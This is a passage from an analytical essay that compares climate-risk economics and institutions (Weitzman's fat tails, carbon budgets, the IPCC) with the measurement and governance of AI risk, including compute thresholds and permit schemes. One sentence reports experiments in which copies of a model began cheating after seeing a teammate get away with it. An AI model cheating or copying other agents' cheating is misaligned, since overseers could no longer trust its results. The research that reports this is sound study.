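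Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. Pooling 22 published studies, he put the chance of more than 7 °C at about 5 per cent and of more than 10 °C at about 1 per cent. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming itself might release, for instance from thawing soils. If feedbacks amplify an initial warming of 1.2 °C, the final warming is

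S = 1.2 / (1 − g),

where g measures the strength of the feedbacks. Weitzman used an estimate that the extra gases would add 0.067 to g. With a sensitivity of 3 °C, g is 0.6, and the addition brings S to only 3.6 °C. With a sensitivity of 7 °C, g is already 0.83, and the same addition brings S to 11.5 °C. Uncertainty about feedbacks thus stretches the upper end of the distribution far more than the middle. Weitzman rounded his results to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20 °C, while calling them extremely crude.

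He argued more generally that limited knowledge fattens the tail of a probability distribution. If a quantity follows a normal distribution with a known average and spread, a result five standard deviations above the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If researchers know the average but have to estimate the spread from ten observations, the chance of a result five estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3,700, because the true spread may be larger than the estimate. More data would help, but nobody can collect data on a world 10 °C warmer.

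The effect on policy depends on whether losses grow faster than probabilities shrink. In the table below, the first degree of warming beyond some danger level costs 1 per cent of a year's world output, and each further degree doubles the loss. Losses can exceed 100 per cent because the damage lasts for years. The chance that warming stops within the first of these degrees is 10 per cent. For each further degree, the chance is either half or a quarter of the previous one.

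| Degree | Loss (% of a year's output) | Chance, halving | Expected loss | Chance, quartering | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Second | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Third | 4 | 2.5% | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.025 |
| Tenth | 512 | 0.02% | 0.1 | 0.00004% | 0.0002 |
| All degrees | | | no limit | | 0.2 |

If losses double with each degree of warming while the probability halves, every degree adds the same expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the probability instead falls to a quarter of its previous value with each degree, each degree adds half as much as the one before, and the total is finite. Both tails are thin by Weitzman's definition, because a fat tail shrinks more slowly than any constant proportion per degree. Losses that keep doubling will therefore always eventually grow faster than a fat tail shrinks.

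Weitzman's dismal theorem is a similar argument about wellbeing. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In a common version, halving someone's income makes that dollar worth four times as much to them, and its value grows without limit as income approaches zero. If the distribution of possible disasters also has a fat enough tail, society should be willing to give up almost anything today to have slightly more in a catastrophe. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided, then gives no usable answer.

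### Nordhaus's objection and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" about uncertainty and people's aversion to risk (Nordhaus 2010). He objected to the assumption that the value of a dollar can rise without limit, which, taken literally, could require society to spend nearly everything it has to remove a minute chance of ruin. He also questioned how Weitzman had pooled the 22 studies, which made high sensitivities look more likely than they would if each study were treated as another measurement of the same quantity.

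In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that he cared more about the basic idea than about its mathematical form. He had already accepted that a usable model needs some upper limit on losses. But the limit would have to represent something like the value of civilisation, so it would be enormous, and the results would depend on it. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's own models used the same assumption about money, so if it gave absurd results for extreme warming, those models were unreliable there too.

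The table helps to show when each of them is right. If the chance halves with each degree and losses can't exceed one year's world output, the expected loss is about 0.9 per cent of a year's output. Raising the limit to a hundred years' output increases this only to 1.5 per cent, so Nordhaus could reasonably say that the extremes make little difference. If the chance falls by just a quarter with each degree, raising the limit increases the expected loss from about 9 per cent to about 130 per cent. In that case the answer depends mostly on the value placed on civilisation, as Weitzman said.

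Weitzman's strongest criticism of the standard models was that economists fitted a damage formula to modest warming and then extended it to high temperatures. For example, the percentage of output lost at T °C of warming could be 0.5 × T² or 0.5 × 2ᵀ. Both formulas give 2 per cent at 2 °C and 8 per cent at 4 °C, but at 7 °C the first gives about 25 per cent and the second 64 per cent. Careful observation of a world 2 °C warmer would hardly help anyone choose between them. The same problem affects the reassuring GDP figures that Burgess and colleagues cite.

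The evidence on climate sensitivity has improved since 2009, and the upper tail, though still there, is thinner than Weitzman feared. The IPCC now considers 2.5 to 4 °C likely and 2 to 5 °C very likely, which leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 5 °C. Weitzman gave the same chance to more than 7 °C. Kemp and colleagues give an 18 per cent chance of more than 4.5 °C, which looks too high because the IPCC's likely range, read in the usual way, leaves only about 17 per cent for everything above 4 °C.

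### Applying fat tails to AI

A 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the research organisation Resources for the Future, applies Weitzman's reasoning to AI. It calls AI "like climate change on steroids" because the danger is global, possibly irreversible and could arrive within years instead of decades. Its author does not know how likely a catastrophe is, but argues that even a small chance justifies strong rules now. He or she also argues that decisions about releasing dangerous systems should not be left to company executives, and that legislators should work with the industry on safeguards.

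The point about timing is persuasive. Weitzman worried that people might learn too slowly about a sensitive climate to change course, and AI could leave them far less time. But the essay adopts his conclusion without comparable evidence. Climate sensitivity is a defined quantity that scientists estimate from physics, warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past, and new evidence has narrowed the range. Existential risk from AI has no probability distribution grounded in evidence of this kind. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at a median of 3 per cent, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument did not bring the two groups' estimates together.

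Weitzman might reply that greater ignorance makes the tail fatter. But he also said that researchers assessing extremes must depend on their prior beliefs "more than one might wish". Data constrain the middle of the distribution for climate sensitivity, while estimates of AI risk depend almost entirely on prior beliefs. People who start out worried and people who don't can therefore both use the argument without ever having to change their minds.

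An argument for preventing extreme outcomes also has to count the extreme outcomes that prevention could lead to. One example in *Climate Endgame* is the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. This might improve the most likely outcome but make the worst outcomes worse, because suddenly stopping the spraying would cause abrupt warming. Restricting AI could likewise carry a small risk of disaster, such as a pandemic that better AI would have helped to stop. Almost any restriction would look justified if we counted only the dangers of developing AI.

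Researchers studying accumulative AI risk could at least collect data on smaller harms. They could record the cost of each AI failure and measure how much rarer losses become as they get larger, as insurers do with storms. The resulting curve would describe the failures seen so far, but extending it to the end of civilisation would raise the same difficulty as the two damage formulas.

### Opposite gaps

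Climate research started from measurements of a real process, so it has produced many results on moderate warming and few on collapse. Research on existential risk from AI began before anyone had built a dangerous system, with philosophers reasoning about what a superintelligence might do. Kasirzadeh argues that the field neglected the slower, accumulative route. Burgess and colleagues similarly argue that in climate research, attention to extreme scenarios can crowd out more plausible ones.

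Researchers study gradual harms from AI, such as job losses and biased decisions, but little research connects these harms to an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. Climate research lacks the same connection. The strand of *Climate Endgame* on fragile societies may therefore be more useful for AI than the strand on very high temperatures. A model of how a food crisis weakens a government could also include mass unemployment or a collapse of trust in the news.

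AI researchers could also learn from RCP8.5, which specified emissions for every year, so people could compare it with what happened and eventually reject it. People can keep believing a scenario about superintelligence, or about a gradual slide into chaos, indefinitely if it doesn't include predictions for specific dates.

### Is climate change existential itself?

Climate change may seem a strange model for existential risk from AI if it cannot end humanity or permanently ruin its future. People disagree about whether it is an existential risk partly because they use the term differently. In *The existential risk space of climate change*, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) connect existential risk with physical survival, basic needs and whether places remain habitable. In that sense, sea-level rise is plainly an existential risk for people on a low-lying atoll. Kemp and colleagues set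 aside the usual definition, the loss of humanity's long-term potential, as too ambiguous for scientific work. They define a global catastrophe as the death of a quarter of the world's population within years or decades, along with the breakdown of critical systems such as food supply. Today that would mean about 2 billion deaths, but humanity could still recover.

Toby Ord used the stricter meaning in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests). He made these personal judgements before ChatGPT was released and before the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity. They are useful mainly for showing how differently one careful author saw the two dangers.

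Ord's estimates seem to count against the accumulative hypothesis. Greenhouse gases have been building up for two centuries, yet he thought they were very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. If climate change, the best-studied example of accumulation, is a hundred times less dangerous than AI, the danger from AI presumably comes from something other than accumulation. Ord's figure for AI did mostly reflect a decisive pathway, in which people lose control to systems more capable than themselves.

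Arguments for the accumulative pathway therefore cannot rely on the 1 in 10 estimate. An estimate for that pathway might be closer to Ord's figure for climate change, or higher if AI weakens people's ability to respond in ways that warming does not. Ord's climate figure is also an imperfect comparison, because he treats some indirect effects, such as a greater danger of war, separately as risk factors, and these effects most resemble the accumulative hypothesis.

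The disagreement about both dangers is over whether a badly damaged civilisation would recover. Europe probably lost at least a quarter of its people to the Black Death in the fourteenth century, and its towns, universities and trade survived. But most Europeans then grew their own food or lived near people who did.

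## The carbon budget and the missing measure of AI risk

Researchers could reject RCP8.5 because it specified emissions in tonnes, which they can convert into degrees with a single number. According to the IPCC's sixth assessment, every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted warms the world by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The relationship is almost linear, so it also holds for small amounts. A large coal-fired power station that emits 10 million tonnes a year for 40 years warms the world by about 0.0002 °C. No thermometer could detect that, but researchers can add it to the warming from other power stations.

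With a number like the carbon budget for AI, governments could work out how much each model adds to the danger and how much more the world can tolerate. Training compute is the usual candidate for the AI equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

### Why only the total matters

Warming rises in a nearly straight line with total CO2 emissions because two effects roughly cancel out. CO2 already absorbs most of the heat at the wavelengths where it absorbs best, so one more part per million today traps only about two-thirds as much extra heat as it would have before industrialisation. But land and ocean take up a smaller share of each tonne as total emissions grow, which leaves more of it in the air.

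The timing of emissions also matters little. As land and ocean slowly absorb the CO2 from an emission, its heating effect weakens, but the deep ocean gradually warms and draws less heat away from the surface. These effects roughly cancel, so the surface stays about as warm as it was a decade or so after the emission. A tonne of CO2 emitted in 1950 therefore causes about as much warming as a tonne emitted in 2020.

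Many climate scientists attributed this second balance to ocean mixing, which carries both heat and carbon into deep water. But when researchers suddenly quadrupled CO2 in five climate models, the ocean's heat uptake and carbon uptake developed quite differently, and uptake on land mattered too. The straight line seems to result from several processes that happen to offset one another. AI could in principle have a similar regularity that nobody has predicted, but someone would have to find it in data.

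Because warming depends on the total CO2 emitted, it continues until net emissions reach zero. A temperature limit also implies a carbon budget, which is how much CO2 people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below that limit.

### Working out what is left

The newest figures come from Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, an annual update of the IPCC's main numbers. Human activity had warmed the world by an average of 1.24 °C over the decade 2016 to 2025. Other pollutants will probably add 0.10 °C, partly because cleaner air contains fewer of the particles that reflect sunlight. For a limit of 1.5 °C, that leaves

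1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C,

which corresponds to

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 356 billion tonnes of CO2.

The 1.24 °C figure is for the middle of the decade, and people emitted another 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks use up about 7 billion more. That leaves about 136 billion tonnes, which Forster and colleagues give as 130 billion. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so this budget would last a little over three years from the start of 2026.

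That figure gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The table compares it with stricter odds and higher limits.

| Limit | Budget for a 50% chance (billion tonnes) | Years at 2025 emissions | Budget for an 83% chance (billion tonnes) | Years at 2025 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 130 | 3 | 30 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 °C | 500 | 12 | 300 | 7 |
| 2 °C | 1,050 | 25 | 690 | 16 |

At the 2025 rate, the world used up the 30 billion tonnes in the top row by about September 2026.

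Each of these budgets could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how fast countries cut methane and other pollutants. That uncertainty is larger than the 130 billion tonnes left for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. In 2020 that budget was about 500 billion tonnes. Emissions since then account for roughly 250 billion tonnes of the drop, and most of the rest comes from a higher estimate of how much warming will result from reducing the air pollution that cools the planet.

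Even the emissions figures depend on accounting rules. National inventories of greenhouse gases for 2023 add up to the equivalent of 45.7 billion tonnes of CO2, while Forster and colleagues estimate 56.3 billion. Most of the gap arises because governments subtract the CO2 absorbed by forests on managed land that grow faster in CO2-rich air. A measure can therefore be useful even when experts disagree about a fifth of its value, provided they know why they disagree.

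### A limit mistaken for a cliff

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. Carbon budgets expressed those limits as an amount of carbon dioxide that ministers and campaigners could divide among countries and years.

This precision had a drawback. Many people came to see 1.5 °C as a cliff edge, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career trying to get people to care about climate change. Scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures, and the effects of crossing them would play out over a decade in some cases and thousands of years in others. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost, and switched to saying that every fraction of a degree matters.

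The new slogan is closer to the science. The IPCC expects most damaging changes to become more widespread with each increase in warming, and abrupt changes to become more likely. Another year of emissions at the 2025 rate adds about 0.02 °C, so a world that overshoots the 1.5 °C budget by five years is about a tenth of a degree warmer than it would otherwise be. That is worse, but it is not the sharp cutoff suggested by saying that the budget runs out in three years.

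The essay's author sees the same habit in arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive and which benchmark would prove it. He or she doubts that AI will turn from safe to dangerous overnight, which seems right for harms that accumulate. A decisive pathway might have a sharp threshold, for instance if a system became able to improve itself without human help. But nobody knows where that threshold would be, so the author's advice to look for preparations that work in any scenario still makes sense.

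### Trading tonnes

Because a tonne of CO2 causes the same warming wherever it comes from, one company can cut emissions on behalf of another. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes, and a government wants the total to fall from 200 to 160. The first factory can cut emissions for €20 a tonne and the second for €80. If each has to cut 20 tonnes, the total cost is €2,000. If the government instead issues 160 permits and lets the factories trade them, the first will cut all 40 tonnes for €800 and sell its spare permits to the second.

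The European Union opened the first large carbon market in 2005. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Joel Christoph recounts that governments handed out too many permits, the price crashed, and critics declared the experiment dead. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. Subsidies for renewable energy and cheaper wind and solar power also contributed to the fall. Regulators could tell that the first cap was too loose by comparing the number of permits with the number of tonnes emitted.

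### One company's share of a flood

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz, a city in the Peruvian Andes below a lake swollen by melting glaciers. In 2015 he sued RWE, Germany's largest emitter of greenhouse gases. As Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains, he asked the company to help pay to protect his property from a flood, in proportion to its share of the world's industrial emissions. This came to roughly €17,000. His lawyers first put the share at 0.47 per cent, but by the 2025 hearings it had dropped to 0.38 per cent because RWE's part of the global total had shrunk during the case. According to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, his lawyer declared the other 0.09 percentage points of the claim settled.

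The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim on 28 May 2025. Its experts had put the chance of a flood threatening Lliuya's home within 30 years at about 1 per cent, which the judges considered too low. Lliuya's side argued that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock above the lake. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that this "climate factor" raised the probability to 10 or even 20 per cent, but the court thought its experts had already accounted for the warming climate.

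However, the judges mostly agreed with Lliuya on the principle. RWE had argued that its 0.38 per cent share was too small to matter. The court replied that the share should be compared with those of other emitters, and that RWE was a large emitter by that standard. It also held that the company could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that permits for its power stations did not free it from liability. SpaceDaily quotes a court statement that a polluter who refuses to take preventive measures may have to pay "in proportion to their share of the emissions".

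RWE (2025) says the attempt to set a precedent failed. The company is partly right, since the judges never had to decide whether its emissions had melted this glacier, or by how much. But other claimants can still use the court's reasoning. Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have sued the Swiss cement company Holcim over its 0.42 per cent share.

The court's reply about drops would suit accumulative harm from AI well, because it prevents each contributor from using the size of the total to excuse its own share. But it only works if every contribution is measured in the same unit. An AI company might account for 60 per cent of the industry's training compute, 20 per cent of its users and 5 per cent of reported incidents. If AI had caused a town's local newspaper to close, a judge would have no obvious reason to pick any of these figures as the company's share of the blame.

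### Counting operations

Training compute has real attractions as a measure. Developers can estimate it before they train a model, using the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Computing on this scale also takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. And models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

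Lawmakers have used these advantages. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria such as their abilities and number of users. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

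California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, counting any compute the developer later spends on modifying the model. Developers that exceed this threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which almost by definition leaves out accumulative harm.

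The EU threshold was out of date before the Commission could enforce it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher one in July 2025 to spare local companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

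The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not roll back any rules that already applied. The law is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

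Neither law sets anything like a carbon budget, because each threshold applies to one model at a time. Twenty models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would together use 18 times the EU threshold without any of them crossing it.

### Permits for compute

Christoph proposes capping the total compute available for high-stakes training runs over a given period. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes, and developers would need tradable permits. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the danger of misuse. Their findings would set a multiplier on the permits required, so a careful developer would need fewer for the same amount of compute. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating, and money from permit auctions could pay for evaluators in countries that have none.

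For example, suppose that a permit for 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1 million and two companies each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, so it pays $50 million. The other has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2, so it pays $200 million. The second company could therefore justify spending up to $150 million to earn the better rating, which is a stronger incentive than most voluntary commitments provide.

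Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and presents the permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. The multiplier is meant to account for the difference between compute and harm. But to set it correctly, evaluators would have to know how dangerous each training run is, and if they knew that, a government could charge for the danger directly. Without that knowledge, companies will compete to impress the evaluators. A carbon market doesn't require this judgement, because every tonne has the same multiplier.

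Christoph points to banking regulation, which already requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because before the 2008 financial crisis the rules treated highly rated mortgage securities as very safe, and banks bought enormous quantities of them.

### Why compute has no constant

One could object that CO2 emissions aren't a measure of harm either. The 0.45 °C figure relates emissions to temperature, but the damage at a given temperature still depends on where people live and how well they can protect themselves. The corresponding steps for AI would be from compute to capability and from capability to harm. Climate scientists have a constant only for the first step, so it would be unfair to demand one that covers both steps for AI.

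AI also lacks a constant relating compute to capability, comparable to the warming effect of a tonne of CO2, which stays the same when power stations improve. Suppose that algorithms become twice as efficient each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today could then be matched with 5 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years. If a law is meant to cover everything at least as capable as today's 10²⁵ FLOP models, its threshold has to halve every year. In practice, companies ask governments to raise the threshold as cheaper chips push more models over it. Raising it would exempt more of the newly efficient models.

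Training is also only part of the compute. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier. If its users generate a trillion tokens a day, they will use as much compute in 45 days as the developer used to train it. Some of that compute makes the model more capable, since a model that works on a problem for longer often solves more of it. Kasirzadeh lists this as one reason why testing a model before release is not enough, and the software that people build around the model as another.

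The second half of the chain varies even more. In Vaid's experiments, copies of a model that rarely cheated alone usually did so once they had seen a teammate get away with it, though their training compute was identical. The same model can also replace a call centre's staff or help a clinic with its paperwork. It could even reduce the total danger, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do, whereas a tonne of CO2 always warms the planet.

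Kasirzadeh borrows the terms "reliable" and "valid" from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if different people get the same result, and valid if it captures what they want to know. Training compute is fairly reliable but has low validity as a measure of risk, and counting it more precisely won't raise its validity.

### Incidents and indicators

Counting incidents would measure harm more directly, but the count depends heavily on what share of incidents people report. If 1,000 failures occur each year and the share reported rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the count triples even though the number of failures is the same. The count can also rise because more people use AI. Dividing by the amount of use would help with the second problem, and weighting by severity would stop a rude chatbot reply from counting as much as a hospital system failure.

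Besides missing gradual harms, incident counts record damage only after it has happened, whereas scientists can use carbon emissions to anticipate damage decades ahead.

A set of indicators looks more promising, and climate scientists already use this approach. Forster and colleagues track twelve sets of indicators, drawn from more than 40 datasets, that run from emissions through concentrations and the planet's heat balance to temperature, heatwaves and sea level. Because physics connects these quantities, scientists can check one against another. The planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it loses, has lately grown faster than expected. Researchers are looking for the cause, which might be measurement errors, changes in clouds or a climate more sensitive than they thought.

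Each part of an AI risk could have its own indicators. Tests for dangerous abilities would describe the hazard. The number of people and essential services that rely on a model would describe exposure, and the share of them with no backup would describe vulnerability. The time that services take to recover from an outage would give some indication of the response. EU law already includes the number of business users among its criteria for designating models.

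Indicators of AI risk can move in opposite directions. If models get better at writing malicious software while hospitals get better at working without computers, it is unclear whether the overall risk has gone up. Climate scientists could answer a comparable question by looking at the temperature. AI researchers would have to choose how to weight each indicator, and companies would lobby for weights that favoured them. Kasirzadeh raises a similar worry about the numbers in company safety policies, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe. A company with a risky system has reason to argue for a higher threshold. Even without a single measure of overall risk, a government can act on one bad indicator, for instance by requiring backups once most hospitals in a region depend on the same model.

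### When a poor measure is better than none

Christoph's answer to all these difficulties is that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". Whether this holds depends on what people do to avoid the price. A factory can avoid paying for carbon permits by emitting less CO2, which is what the regulator wants, but an AI developer can avoid paying for compute permits by training a smaller model more efficiently and letting it run for longer, which may not reduce the danger. Christoph acknowledges that developers could also split a run into pieces that each stay below the limit.

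Climate policy shows how relying on a partial measure of harm can backfire. European governments taxed cars according to their CO2 emissions, which favoured diesel engines. Diesel cars burned less fuel per kilometre, but many of them emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which worsened city air. The tax was a reasonable way to reduce CO2 but poorly suited to reducing the total harm from cars. Compute permits could similarly shift AI development towards small, efficient models that anyone can copy, which regulators would find harder to monitor than a few large data centres.

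Mistakes matter less when compute only determines which models deserve a closer look, which is roughly how the EU uses it. A harmless model that crosses the threshold means some unnecessary paperwork for its developer, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that stays below it. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy similarly required new safety tests each time compute grew fourfold. These rules can work as long as larger models tend to be more dangerous and the rules are updated every year or two, so they don't need a constant that connects operations to damage.

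That tendency is most useful for the decisive pathway, which concerns the few most capable systems. On the accumulative pathway, a cheap model that a hundred million people consult every day may displace more workers or spread more falsehoods than a far larger one in a laboratory, yet inspectors using a compute threshold would be sent to the larger one.

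## The IPCC and the speed of AI

Governments accept the figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 largely because of how the IPCC arrived at it. Hundreds of scientists reviewed the published evidence, and delegates from almost every country then agreed on the wording of the summary. Several groups of experts are trying to give governments a similar shared account of AI. But the IPCC's last full assessment took more than seven years, and AI can change a great deal within months.

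### How the IPCC works

The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988. Its authors review published research and judge how well the evidence supports each conclusion, but the IPCC does no research of its own. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC chooses its authors and how they reach agreement. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a board of scientists chooses among them for their expertise while balancing regions, disciplines and gender. The authors form three working groups, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation. They discuss the evidence until they agree, and never vote. If they can't agree, they describe the disagreement in the report.

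IPCC reports use fixed scales to describe uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. The IPCC separately rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. A probability of 50 per cent can come with very high confidence, as with a tossed coin. The IPCC's sea-level ranges for the next 2,000 years look precise but come with low confidence.

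Other scientists and governments then comment on the drafts. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote the latest assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Those figures cover only the physical science volume, and the scientists who wrote it also had to answer about 78,000 review comments.

Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Their changes must be consistent with the full report, but they can still delete true claims. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts that showed how emissions had grown in countries at different income levels. Some feared that the charts would weaken their position in negotiations over who should cut emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

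The sixth assessment cycle began in October 2015. The three main volumes came out in August 2021, February 2022 and April 2022, and a synthesis of all three followed in March 2023. The first volume could include only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021, so its evidence was at least two years old when the synthesis appeared. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and should end with a synthesis by late 2029. Governments have argued at several meetings over whether the main volumes should be ready in time for the next review of progress under the Paris Agreement, in 2028.

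### Influence and caution

Bommasani connects the IPCC's six assessments with major climate agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and credits the panel with broad changes that improved climate outcomes. The timing is consistent with a link to the agreements. For example, governments adopted the UNFCCC two years after the first assessment of 1990. The panel also gave negotiators a common set of facts, so they could spend their time on who should do what. Yet yearly CO2 emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60 per cent since 1990, so a scientific consensus isn't enough to stop an accumulating harm.

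The process may also make the IPCC too cautious. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists lean towards the less alarming end of the evidence. For instance, sea level had risen since the early 1990s at a rate near the top of the range the IPCC projected in 2001. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration of ice flow because the IPCC did not think it could quantify it, but many readers took 59 centimetres for the worst case.

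Brysse and her co-authors trace this tendency to the values of science. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, and one who raises a false alarm may lose more respect than one who underestimates a danger. Requiring unanimity can strengthen the tendency. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 2, 5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Their average is 8.4 per cent, but the strongest statement all five would sign is that the chance is at least 2 per cent.

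The evidence for this bias consists of selected cases, so it doesn't show how often the IPCC errs in each direction. The panel has sometimes overestimated climate change or its effects. Its first assessment projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions kept growing, somewhat more than occurred. Its 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. That mistake helped prompt the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman to request an independent review of the panel's procedures in 2010. Brysse and her co-authors acknowledge that overestimates occur but think they are less frequent than underestimates.

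### The two AI assessments

In 2023, Ho and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, considered an IPCC-like "Commission on Frontier AI". They thought its aim worthwhile but doubted that it could build a consensus. The IPCC could draw on an established science, which gives its authors some protection from political pressure. Research on the risks of advanced AI, by contrast, was thin, and experts disagreed about the basics. They suggested that less formal scientific panels might keep up with AI better. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, now chairs one of the two main international assessments of AI and co-chairs the other.

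The first of these is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for an assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. According to the UK government, an interim version came out before the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report in February.

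More than 30 people wrote the second report, and over 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) commented on a draft, as did AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. Unlike the IPCC's delegates, the advisers could not approve or block the text. This makes a yearly report possible and spares the writers a negotiation like the one in Berlin, but governments can more easily ignore a summary they never agreed to.

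The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the first edition covered in 2025. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is most useful for emerging risks because they are especially uncertain, and that other bodies, such as the UN's new scientific panel, can cover the broader concerns.

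The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The members come from every region of the world and do not represent their governments. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, is one of its two co-chairs. The panel first met in March and finished a preliminary report within three months, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report states a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. Like the IPCC, the panel aims to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do.

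The panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. According to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, the panel gathers scientific evidence, and the Dialogue is where companies, other organisations and the UN's 193 member states discuss what to do about it. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

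Bommasani, who also helped write the 2026 safety report, thinks the AI field still has no proper way to form a consensus. This requires a whole scientific community to debate the evidence and settle on a position, which goes beyond summarising it. Bommasani proposes giving this job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. The idea has some appeal for technical questions, although the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry. For questions about unemployment or public trust, a conference of people who mostly build AI seems a poor substitute for the IPCC's mixture of disciplines.

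### Who would notice slow harm

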